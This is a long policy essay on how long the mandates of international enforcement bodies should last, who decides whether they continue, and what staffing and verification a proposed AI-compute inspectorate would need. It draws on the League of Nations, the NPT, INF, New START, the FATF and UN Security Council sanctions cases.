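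In 2024 more than 15 percent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", meaning without new money. Such resolutions were more than four times as common as in 2000. A review in 2006 identified the gap between mandates and resources, but it examined mandates one by one, became unmanageable and achieved little. About 50 citations in the current budget papers refer to mandates that look inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which ended in 2015.

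These counts cover everything the UN does, including thousands of requests for reports and meetings, so they are better evidence of drafting habits than of enforcement. Peacekeeping missions, the closest thing in the sample to enforcement bodies, do have clear review procedures. But even where a review is due, officials found a tendency to renew mandates by default.

In *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, the blogger casquebleu thinks the problem is smaller than it looks because most existing mandates are less than ten years old and obsolete ones fall away in the normal course of business. The blogger also warns that a formal review can turn into a bitter negotiation because every mandate has supporters. But a mandate with a recent date is not necessarily new. According to the Secretary-General's report, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 have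 closely repeated earlier versions.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/251, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), on 31 March 2026 by 168 votes to 4. The United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution to strengthen the work* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia. Members agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They agreed to include termination clauses only "as appropriate". Anyone who proposes a new mandate must circulate a short note that includes its likely cost.

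Members agreed to fund mandates with clear costs that existing budgets cannot absorb, but a government that wants a task done without new funding only has to argue that the budget can absorb it. Members also excluded mandates that create institutions from the planned clean-up of old mandates, unless they agree otherwise. If the Assembly founded an AI inspectorate, it would have to include a review clause, but the clean-up would normally skip the founding mandate. None of these rules would bind states that founded the inspectorate by a separate treaty.

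The details are still unsettled. A working group first met on 8 May 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*, 2026) and has until 30 April 2027 to finish its tasks, which include writing model review and retirement clauses.

### The IAEA's workload and budget

The IAEA is the nearest existing comparison for an AI inspectorate. In 2019 its inspection system, known as safeguards, covered about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field that year. The regular safeguards budget was a little over 140 million euros, and the department had fewer than a thousand staff, only a few hundred of them inspectors. (These are rounded figures for one year. A drafter who wants a benchmark should take current ones from the agency's annual report.)

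Over the 2010s, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by roughly a fifth, while member states held the regular budget almost flat after inflation. The agency relied more on cameras, seals and remote data, and stopped giving similar plants equal attention.

The IAEA also took on extra work with voluntary funding. Monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost it about 9 million euros a year, and donations covered much of that. Its capacity grew with its mandate in this case, but that depended on governments choosing to pay. In 2021 Iran began to withdraw the extra access that the deal had given inspectors, and more money could not restore it.

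The 1946 estimate was 300 inspectors for one plant, while the IAEA covers the world with a few hundred, mainly because its task is narrower. Its inspectors mostly account for nuclear material and try to detect in time whether enough for a bomb has gone missing. They do not monitor scientists. An AI body's workload will likewise depend on what its mandate requires it to determine.

### How many inspectors 500 data centres would need

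The inputs in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a treaty covers 500 data centres, and the body must inspect each one four times a year with a team of three who stay for five days:

> 500 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 5 days = 30,000 person-days a year

If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, with the rest going to travel, training, analysis and leave, the body needs 300 inspectors. Their combined 30,000 field days would be more than twice the IAEA's total in 2019, for fewer than half as many sites.

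Now suppose the states also want two inspectors present every day at the 50 largest sites:

> 50 sites × 2 inspectors × 365 days = 36,500 person-days a year

One added sentence in the mandate more than doubles the work, to 66,500 person-days, which requires 665 inspectors at the same rate. Inspectors who live near a site might manage 200 days a year, which would cut the number of additional inspectors from 365 to about 183. If "present" means around the clock, in three shifts, the number of additional inspectors triples. At an assumed 250,000 dollars per inspector, including support, the original 300 inspectors would cost 75 million dollars a year and 665 would cost about 166 million.

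The number of sites matters most, and it depends on the smallest site that the treaty covers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state trying to evade a ban on large training runs could spread a run across many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch even relatively small sites. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one such site would take about 579 days to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Ten sites working together would take about 58 days, so a prohibited run could start and finish between quarterly visits. Inspectors would need either to visit more often or to have another way of monitoring sites between visits.

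If a lower threshold brought 2,000 sites into the treaty, the quarterly visits alone would take 120,000 person-days and 1,200 inspectors. A drafter should do this calculation for the cheapest and the most expensive reading of each clause and ask the states which reading they intend to fund.

### What current technology can check

More inspectors will not help if they cannot measure what the treaty limits. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, and they find that the simplest check, which could start at once, is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires consent but no new technology, and it would show where the declared chips are but not what they are being used for.

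*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. The table combines some of its ratings with Scher and Thiergart's findings.

| What the body wants to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Physical counts and cameras | Available now, given access |
| Who rents large amounts of compute | Cloud providers' billing records | Available now, but does not cover privately owned sites |
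| Whether a site runs at high power for long periods | Electricity meters | Available now, but cannot alone tell AI training from climate simulation |
| Whether a workload is AI training | Software that classifies chip activity | 95 percent accurate in one set of cooperative tests; nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Whether separate groups of chips could train one model together | Limits on the data links between them | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
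| How many operations a chip has performed | Tamper-resistant meters on the chip | Needs years of research and development |

A training cap depends most on the last row. Some existing chips count their operations, but manufacturers built those counters to find faults, and an operator can reach them through the chip's control software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began on the day a treaty took effect, the body would wait between five and a half and eight years for its main instrument. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one option, a secure processor added to existing chips, which they think engineers could probably design and test in under two years.

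Until then, access can often take the place of technology. An operator could keep a register of everything its chips do, and a verifier could re-run a sample of the declared jobs to check it. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Interviews and whistleblower protection need no special hardware.

Limiting the data links in the table could shrink the inspectors' task, much as the 1946 consultants wanted to do. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then look for forbidden connections instead of trying to work out what a permitted calculation was for.

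A treaty can bind states to a cap in FLOP while giving the body a first duty in units its inspectors can count. A duty to "verify that no model exceeds 10^26 FLOP" would require instruments that do not exist. The treaty could instead require the body to "count the declared chips at each site and examine their external connections every three months", for which it would need inspectors, a budget and access to the sites. The treaty can add the duty to measure FLOP once a named technical panel has certified a meter and the states have paid for its installation.

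## Choosing a fixed term or an unlimited one

States that give an international body a duty and the means to carry it out must also decide how long the arrangement will last. In the spring of 1919, governments argued about this when they considered the draft Covenant of the League of Nations, its founding treaty. Article X obliged every member to preserve the territory and independence of every other member against outside attack. The draft set no end date for this obligation, and Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, thought it should.

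### Root's temporary guarantee and lasting inspection

When the chairman of the Republican Party asked for his opinion of the draft League of Nations Covenant, Root (1919) answered in *Letter of Honorable Elihu Root to Honorable Will H. Hays* that his first impulse had been to strike out Article X. He thought a perpetual guarantee would freeze the borders that the winners of one war preferred. This was bound to fail, in his view, as he believed similar attempts had after 1648, 1815 and 1878, and would also do harm, because "no generation can impose its will" on later ones in such matters.

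He kept the article because the Allies had to settle and enforce new borders in the countries that had lost the war or collapsed during it, and he thought the United States could not withdraw while they did so. Britain, France, Italy and Belgium had fewer than 130 million people between them that year, against about 280 million in those countries. His amendment let any party end its obligation under Article X by giving one year's notice, starting five years after signature, so the guarantee would have lasted at least six years.

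Root put no end date on inspection. Under the draft, members would limit their armaments and exchange full information about them, and a permanent commission would give advice. He expected some governments to lie because their officials would think it their duty to conceal. A state that suspected its neighbour of arming in secret would do the same, and the limits would collapse. So he wanted the commission to have "full power of inspection and verification" over armaments, munitions and the industries behind them. He wrote that every country should accept this, just as an honest treasurer accepts an independent audit.

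These positions are consistent because the guarantee would commit members to fight for particular borders, and the case for those borders could weaken as circumstances changed. Inspection would commit them only to let others see the facts, which they would need for as long as any limit on arms existed. In other mandates too, a time limit makes most sense for a clause that fixes an outcome later governments may reject, and least sense for a duty to disclose.

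Root proposed a separate time limit for membership. The League would hold a conference to revise the Covenant between five and ten years after signature, and from then on any member could leave on a year's notice. He called the whole agreement "necessarily tentative", because nobody yet knew which states would join, what the arms limits would be, or when the defeated countries would be admitted.

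By June, Root no longer thought a time limit was enough. In his *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge* (1919), he advised the Senate to refuse Article X altogether. In ten or twenty years, he wrote, Americans would not send their young men to fight for causes they might not believe in, and the country would have made a promise it could not keep. If the security of western Europe required the United States to defend France, he thought it should promise exactly that, which would limit the commitment by task instead of by time.

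### What France wanted and what the League adopted

The French wanted lasting security and inspection. Their delegate, Léon Bourgeois, proposed an international control of troops and armaments to which all members would submit, and a permanent organisation to plan military and naval action, so that the League could enforce its obligations at once in an emergency. M. Florence Wilson records in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* that the other delegations rejected both. As a concession, the British offered an advisory commission that could act only when the League's Council asked it to. France kept objecting until the final session on 28 April. In July its foreign minister was still promising to press for the military organisation, as the Taranaki Daily News reported in *League of Nations* (1919).

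Root's proposals alarmed people who shared the French view. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1919) pointed out that America's guarantee might last no more than six years, by which time Germany could have recovered and begun to prepare for another war. The British weekly confused Root's terms for leaving Article X with his terms for leaving the League, but its six-year figure was right for the guarantee. Two weeks later, The Spectator (1919) paraphrased the French as asking what kind of security the League offered if its own authors "provide for its temporary character".

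A six-year guarantee starting in 1919 would have come up for renewal in 1925, the year of the Locarno agreements and ten years before Germany reintroduced conscription. It would have looked less necessary then than at almost any other time between the wars. Drafters who set a term based on the dangers they can see may find that it expires during a lull.

That August, President Wilson told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the guarantee in Article X was "the very backbone of the whole covenant", and that without it the League would be little more than a debating society (*Treaty of Peace with Germany*, 1919). A month later, in *The Pueblo Speech* (1919), he warned that the settlement would "fall down like a house of cards" unless the great governments put their joint power behind it. But he had also assured the senators that the obligation was moral, not legal, that the Council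 could only give advice, and that Congress stayed free to interpret the article each time. This weakened his case, because France would gain little from a promise with no end date if every government could decide for itself whether to act.

President Wilson first proposed that members stay for ten years and could then withdraw on one year's notice. After discussion he dropped the ten-year minimum and accepted withdrawal at any time on two years' notice. Article 1 of the Covenant, reproduced with notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, added the condition that a departing member must have fulfilled all its international obligations. Root feared that a mere accusation would let the Council keep the United States in the League indefinitely. Wilson told the senators that the departing state would judge by its own conscience whether it had met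 the condition.

The Senate never approved the treaty, so the United States never used the withdrawal clause, but Japan and Italy did. Japan gave notice in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly had found against it over its seizure of Manchuria. Italy gave notice in 1937, two years after the Council had found that it broke the Covenant by invading Ethiopia. Both left when their notice periods ended, so the condition about obligations did not keep either country in the League.

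The two years' notice did not achieve much either. Germany stopped taking part in the League's work as soon as it gave notice in October 1933, and Italy kept paying its contributions but did nothing else. By the State Department's list, 17 members had withdrawn and the Soviet Union had been expelled before the rest dissolved the League in April 1946. A notice period keeps a state legally bound, but an inspectorate needs the state to keep admitting inspectors in practice. The withdrawal clause should expressly require inspections to continue until the last day of notice.

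### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year trial

Governments had a similar dispute over duration in 1967 and 1968, when they negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty allows five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs for the time being, and bars all other members from acquiring any. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with no end date.

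Much of the resistance came from America's allies. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for each state that had not given notice. West Germany had no seat at the talks in Geneva, so it pressed its case through the governments that did. Its finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, called the treaty a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions. Neutral Switzerland argued that it could hardly bind itself forever in a field where science moved so fast.

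These states were asked to give up an option permanently in return for benefits they could not yet measure. The five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament in good faith. Nobody knew whether the United States would protect its allies for decades, or whether inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Some Italians and Germans also wanted to leave room for a united Europe with its own nuclear force.

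The two superpowers had a good argument against a short term. A state with reactors and trained physicists could use the time to prepare and have a bomb soon after the treaty lapsed. Its neighbours would know this and prepare as well.

The compromise in the January 1968 drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". Members could also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had put their supreme interests at risk. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

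A drafter has to check whether a body's powers depend on another agreement that could end first. The IAEA's statute has no end date, but its standard inspection agreements with NPT members last only as long as the state remains a party to the treaty. Had the NPT lapsed in 1995, the IAEA would have kept its building and staff but lost the legal basis for most of its inspections.

The conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. More than a hundred governments sponsored a Canadian proposal to make the treaty permanent. They argued that an end date would leave every state unsure whether its neighbours would stay without nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear powers would never disarm completely if the ban on everyone else might run out. They also worried that, because the text provided for only one extension conference, a single further period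 might end with no procedure for renewing the treaty again.

Indonesia and ten other states wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended for rolling periods of 25 years instead of permanently. The five nuclear powers still had their weapons, and the other members could press them to disarm mainly because the treaty would come up for renewal again. Egypt and several other Arab states objected to a permanent commitment while Israel remained outside the treaty.

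On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the states that had doubts got a list of disarmament objectives, a stronger system of reviews every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary amendment would have taken years, but this decision needed no new ratification by national parliaments because the members had already agreed to the procedure in the original text.

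Supporters of permanence can point out that only North Korea has since announced its withdrawal, which, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise. The critics were right about the loss of leverage. The nuclear test ban that headed the list of objectives was ready for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. The 25-year term let states see how the treaty worked before they committed themselves permanently, as Italy and West Germany had wanted. It also made the nuclear powers offer something in return for that commitment, but only once.

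### Why uncertain states prefer short terms

Koremenos used the NPT to test a theory of treaty duration in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). In her model, states can all gain from cooperating, but when they sign they do not know how the gains will be divided. If the agreement is permanent, the division may turn out so lopsided that the loser breaks it. A limited term lets states see how the agreement works and then renegotiate the division.

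Renegotiation takes money and political effort, so states will accept it only if they are uncertain enough about how the gains will be divided, or afraid enough of a bad division, to make it worthwhile. The results of any one year depend partly on luck, and a state that renegotiates too early may be reacting to a bad year rather than a bad agreement. The harder it is to learn from experience, the longer the first term should be. That fits the NPT, whose members needed many years to find out whether the bargain suited them. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos argues that when circumstances keep changing, states do better with a series of terms than with a single renegotiation.

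A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the three lake states spend 18,000 dollars each time they renegotiate the horsepower limit. The limit suits them perfectly on the day they sign, but engines change, and the yearly cost of an outdated limit grows by 1,000 dollars with every year that passes. If they renegotiate every T years, their average yearly cost in thousands of dollars is:

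> 18/T + T/2

As the term gets longer, the first part falls and the second part rises. The total is lowest at six years, when each part is 3 and the states pay 6,000 dollars a year. If engines change four times as fast, the second part becomes 2T and the best term drops to three years.

This leaves out the risk that the talks fail and the limit lapses. Suppose the chance of a lapse is one in ten at each renewal, and a lapse would cost 540,000 dollars in accidents. The expected loss is then 54,000 dollars per renewal, which, added to the 18,000 for the talks, makes 72,000. Using that total in the original formula gives a best term of 12 years. The more harm a lapse would do, the longer the best term, until the states would do better to set no end date and adjust the limit at scheduled reviews.

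An open-ended mandate keeps a rule in force even if states cannot agree to renew it, which is probably the strongest argument for one when the technology is dangerous. But a review may change nothing, because a government that likes the existing terms has little reason to reopen them if the rule continues anyway. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have found this since the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless states renew it, gives every government that wants the rule a reason to negotiate.

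Roughly half of the agreements in Koremenos's random samples of those registered with the United Nations have a finite term. Such terms are more common where she judged the parties to be more uncertain about the future. Her samples cover economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements, though human rights treaties hardly ever expire. Few of the agreements create an inspectorate, so they are better evidence of how governments handle uncertainty in general than of what suits an enforcement body.

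### What happened when the dates arrived

The texts of five treaties show how differently drafters have combined a term with a right to leave.

| Treaty | Term in the text | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant (1919) | None | Two years | Members dissolved the League in 1946 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until 31 December 1936 at the earliest | Two years; one notice ends the treaty for everyone | Ended on 31 December 1936 |
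| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then as the conference decided | Three months | Permanent since 1995 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | None for the ban; 13 years for inspections | Six months | Ended in August 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Ended on 5 February 2026 |

A three-month notice period is short by general standards. Finke reports that four months is at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements. He also surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Washington treaty, and found none that would end as a whole once it met a set test of success. Most of their exit rules cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

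The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. The treaty would continue after 1936 unless a country gave notice to end it. Japan, which had come to resent the ratio, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936.

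An open-ended naval treaty would probably not have kept Japan in for long if its exit clause had resembled the League's. Japan had given notice that it was leaving the League the year before, under a clause that set no earliest exit date. The naval treaty's fixed term may even have delayed Japan's departure. The drafters could, however, have changed the rule that one country's notice ended the treaty for all five. Because of that rule, Britain, the United States and France had to negotiate a new and weaker agreement in 1936 to keep any limits among themselves.

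New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Two days before its first term was due to end in February 2021, the two governments extended it by five years, the most the treaty allowed. Any further extension required a new agreement, and by 2026 relations were too poor to produce one.

Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired. The two sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The end date did not cause this, but it meant that two governments that had stopped cooperating would have had to cooperate again to keep even the treaty's limits.

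Expiry does less harm when another body is ready to take over. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in the early 1950s, had an executive that could fine companies directly. Its 50-year treaty expired on schedule in July 2002. By then the European Community had taken over the regulation of coal and steel, and the expiry drew little attention outside the industry.

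### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty reversed Root's arrangement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to have any again. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years. There was no international body, so each country sent its own inspectors. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each side could also keep inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other country.

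This made sense for destroying the missiles. The two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them by the middle of 1991, and the inspectors then had ten more years to check that the old sites stayed empty. Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban continued, and from then on each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check that the other was complying.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

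The end of inspections probably did not allow Russia to hide the missile. Inspectors could visit only declared sites and might never have seen a new weapon developed elsewhere, and American intelligence found it without them. The loss was more serious for other governments, which had to choose between American claims based on secret evidence and Russian denials. The NATO allies did not jointly endorse the American finding until December 2018. A continuing right to inspect, widened to cover suspected new missiles, could have given Russia a way to clear itself or made its refusal obvious to others.

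Root's arrangement seems the better of the two. If the states are willing to let a ban outlast their right to inspect, the draft should at least let any party call for new inspections when it has evidence of a violation.

### Thirty years of renewals

The Financial Action Task Force is the best example of an enforcement body that went from fixed terms to an open-ended mandate. The G7 created it at its 1989 Paris summit to fight money laundering. It sets standards, sends teams to assess how well countries apply them, and publishes lists of those that fall short. Being listed can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad.

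The member governments of the Financial Action Task Force gave it a temporary mandate and kept renewing it, the last two times for eight years each. In April 2019, with more than a year of the final term left, their ministers made the mandate open-ended. They had come to regard money laundering and terrorist financing as permanent problems, and after 30 years of assessments they had plenty of evidence on how the body worked. In Koremenos's terms, they had little left to learn from another trial period.

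Regular expiry did not keep the task force within its original task, though supporters of sunset clauses often hope it will. Governments that meet to renew a mandate can enlarge it as easily as trim it. The task force began with the proceeds of the drug trade, added terrorist financing in October 2001, weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, and later added the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

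The task force is also unusually easy to renew. No treaty created it, so ministers could extend its mandate by agreement, without asking any parliament. This means a series of short terms takes little extra work. For a body founded by treaty, each renewal could require ratification in dozens of countries, unless the text lets the members renew by a simple decision, as the NPT did.

### How long international organisations survive

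A body without an end date may still not last. In *Inertia and Change in the Constellation of International Governmental Organizations* (1996), Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan found that about a third of the intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981 were gone or inactive by 1992. Their count included many bodies that other organisations had created, and governments can close such bodies easily. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 organisations from 1815 to 2015 and found that more than a third no longer existed.

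In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Gray found that roughly half of the economic organisations she studied were working normally and about a tenth were dead. Nearly four in ten were what she calls zombies, which still had an office and held meetings but made little progress towards their goals. In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with larger secretariats tended to survive longer, perhaps because a large staff can adapt to a crisis or resist being closed.

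A drafter cannot tell from these studies whether a fixed term would shorten or lengthen the life of an inspectorate. Governments may give long terms to bodies they already expect to need, and those bodies would then last longer regardless of the term. Most of the organisations in the samples, which include river commissions, commodity councils and regional banks, enforce nothing. Survival is also a poor measure of success, since a body that closes after finishing its job is counted as a death, and studies that look only at legal existence include zombie organisations among the survivors.

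Still, Gray's figures suggest that an open-ended inspectorate is more likely to become idle than to be abolished. The League's right to investigate Germany, which the Council never used, is an extreme case. A sunset clause would at least force governments to review an idle body. They could get much of the same benefit by requiring the body to publish each year how many inspections its mandate called for and how many it made.

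### Giving each clause its own term

Because the parts of an agreement can end on different dates, the three governments on the lake could write:

> The horsepower limit has no end date, but the governments shall review it every five years. The office may enter harbours while the limit is in force. The schedule of fines ends on 1 June 2036 unless the governments renew it. If the schedule ends, the office shall continue to inspect and to publish its findings.

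Governments are least sure about the fines and most likely to resent them, so the fines have a trial period. If talks about them fail, the fines end, but the limit and the inspectors stay. Some boat owners will no doubt put off buying a legal engine in 2035 in the hope that the fines will lapse. That will do some harm, but much less than if everything expired on the same day.

Because AI is so uncertain, states may want a trial period for more of the text, including the level of a training cap. But they could lose any provision they include in the trial if they cannot agree before the period ends.

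The date a fixed term ends also matters. New START's first term ended 16 days after a new American president took office, so the treaty's survival depended on a decision in his first two weeks. Drafters can't predict when relations will be good, but they can consult election calendars when they set the date. They can also require governments to decide on renewal a year before the term ends, leaving time to try again if the first talks fail.

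## Deciding whose vote continues or ends the mandate

The effect of an end date depends largely on who has to win a vote when it arrives, those who want to continue the mandate or those who want to end it. Suppose the three lake governments agree to decide the office's future on 1 June 2036, and any decision must be unanimous. They could write that the office closes that day unless they vote to renew it, or that it stays open unless they vote to close it. The wording matters only if they disagree. The office then closes under the first wording and stays open under the second, even if two of the three governments wanted the opposite.

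Whether a mandate continues or ends by default, when no decision is made, matters at least as much as its end date. The UN Security Council has the longest record with both defaults. The default matters there because any one of the five permanent members can block a decision to renew or end a mandate.

### The reverse veto

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains that a resolution of the fifteen-member Council needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution that ends an earlier one must meet the same requirements. Once the Council has adopted a measure without an end date, any permanent member can therefore keep it in force by voting against ending it, even if the other fourteen members want it ended. The American law professor David Caron named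 this the reverse veto in 1993.

Caron also concluded that a resolution does not expire by itself when circumstances change. A government that doubts it could ever undo a measure therefore has a reason to block it at the start. He proposed that the Council write a voting rule into the resolution so that a large majority of its members could end the measure and no single state could prevent them. He thought this would make the Council's decisions easier to adopt and also more legitimate, since the ten elected members would gain a real say.

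The reverse veto can still be useful, because it assures a state that made concessions to get a measure adopted that its partners can't drop the measure when they lose interest. The sanctions on Iraq show both this benefit and the drawbacks.

### Almost thirteen years of sanctions on Iraq

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date. The 1991 ceasefire resolution, which also set up the weapons inspections, added two ways for the sanctions to end. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of the government's "policies and practices". Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying from Iraq, which mainly meant oil, would have "no further force or effect" once Iraq had met the weapons requirements and a compensation fund was in place. *Security Council Conflicts Over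 Sanctions* (Graham-Brown, 1995) describes how the permanent members came to disagree about these provisions.

Paragraph 22 required the Council to agree that Iraq had complied before sanctions could end, so a permanent member could veto an exit that looks automatic in the text. By early 1995 Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the paragraph's terms. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to comply with "all relevant resolutions" first, including one on the treatment of its own population that had no precise test for compliance. Graham-Brown reports that the United States meant to keep the sanctions even if it was obviously changing the conditions for lifting them. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq less reason to meet them.

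Still, the two governments that held out in 1995 were partly right. The chief inspector, Rolf Ekeus, doubted Iraq's answers about its past biological weapons work, and that August Iraq admitted it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. If a majority had been able to lift the oil embargo in the spring, the inspectors would have lost much of their leverage just before that admission.

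The sanctions did severe and growing harm to ordinary Iraqis (how many died is still disputed), and they continued for years after Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile. The veto also delayed improvements to the sanctions. When the United States and Britain wanted to replace the blanket restrictions with narrower ones on military and dual-use goods, Russia blocked the change for more than a year at Iraq's request, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Smart sanctions for Iraq* (2002). The Council agreed to it in May 2002.

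A year later the positions had reversed. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *End Game Removing Sanctions in Iraq* describes how the United States and Britain, after overthrowing the Iraqi government, proposed an immediate end to UN sanctions. Russia objected that inspectors first had to certify Iraq's disarmament. The United States and Britain, which had used the reverse veto for a decade, now had to negotiate to avoid one before the Council lifted most of the sanctions on 22 May 2003.

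### Time limits after 2000

Few Council members wanted to repeat this. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, presents the Council's next few cases as the end of unlimited sanctions and has no doubt that time limits were lawful. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, and in July it banned imports of uncertified rough diamonds from Sierra Leone for eighteen months. It also set time limits on new sanctions against the Taliban in December 2000 and Liberia in March 2001.

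In two of these cases the default worked as its supporters hoped. Ethiopia and Eritrea had made peace by the end of 2000, and the embargo on them ran out in May 2001. The Council renewed the diamond ban twice and let it lapse in June 2003, after the war in Sierra Leone had ended. Neither measure needed a vote to end, so nobody could demand concessions in return for allowing it.

The change was incomplete, because the Council again left out an end date when it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006 over their nuclear programmes. Governments seem to accept expiry more readily for measures meant to help end a war than for those meant to stop a state from building a bomb, probably because they worry more about a failed renewal in the second case.

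### The Syria chemical weapons inquiry

A time limit carries the opposite danger, that one state will end a mandate nearly all the others want to keep. In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and the United States both supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The Council gave it a one-year mandate and renewed it for another year in 2016. The investigators blamed some attacks on Islamic State and others on the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

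Russia vetoed the next renewal on 24 October 2017 in a vote of 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later the investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate, and a rival Russian draft also failed. According to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*, the veto was Russia's tenth on Syria.

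The next day Japan proposed an extension of only 30 days, to leave time for talks about the inquiry's methods. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records 12 votes in favour, two against (Russia and Bolivia) and one abstention (China). The inquiry's mandate expired at midnight. Ukraine's delegate pointed out that from the next morning any such effort would have to start from scratch.

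Russia said it would accept an extension if the other members first corrected fundamental flaws in the inquiry. It had some grounds for complaint, since the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and renewal votes exist partly to let dissatisfied members demand changes. But because the mandate lapsed unless renewed, Russia did not have to persuade anyone. If the mandate had continued by default, Russia would have needed nine votes for its reforms, and the inquiry would have continued in the meantime.

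In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, and no international body had the job of identifying who was responsible. That June the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the organisation's staff. The staff's Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings in 2020, and in January 2023 it attributed the Douma attack to the Syrian air force.

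No single state can end the new team with a veto, but the team's requests don't carry the Security Council's authority. The Council had required Syria to cooperate with the old inquiry. The Syrian government called the new team illegitimate and, up to its fall in December 2024, never let the investigators in.

### The North Korea sanctions panel

The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the experts who monitored them had a mandate that ran for only about a year at a time. The Council created this Panel of Experts in 2009. Its eight members, including one from Russia and one from China, investigated violations and reported twice a year. By 2024 Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for.

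On 28 March 2024, thirteen members of the UN Security Council voted to renew the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, China abstained and Russia vetoed. Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to come up for yearly renewal, which would have let it end them by veto too. The other members refused, and the panel closed on 30 April. In its last days, three of its experts reported that debris from a January strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

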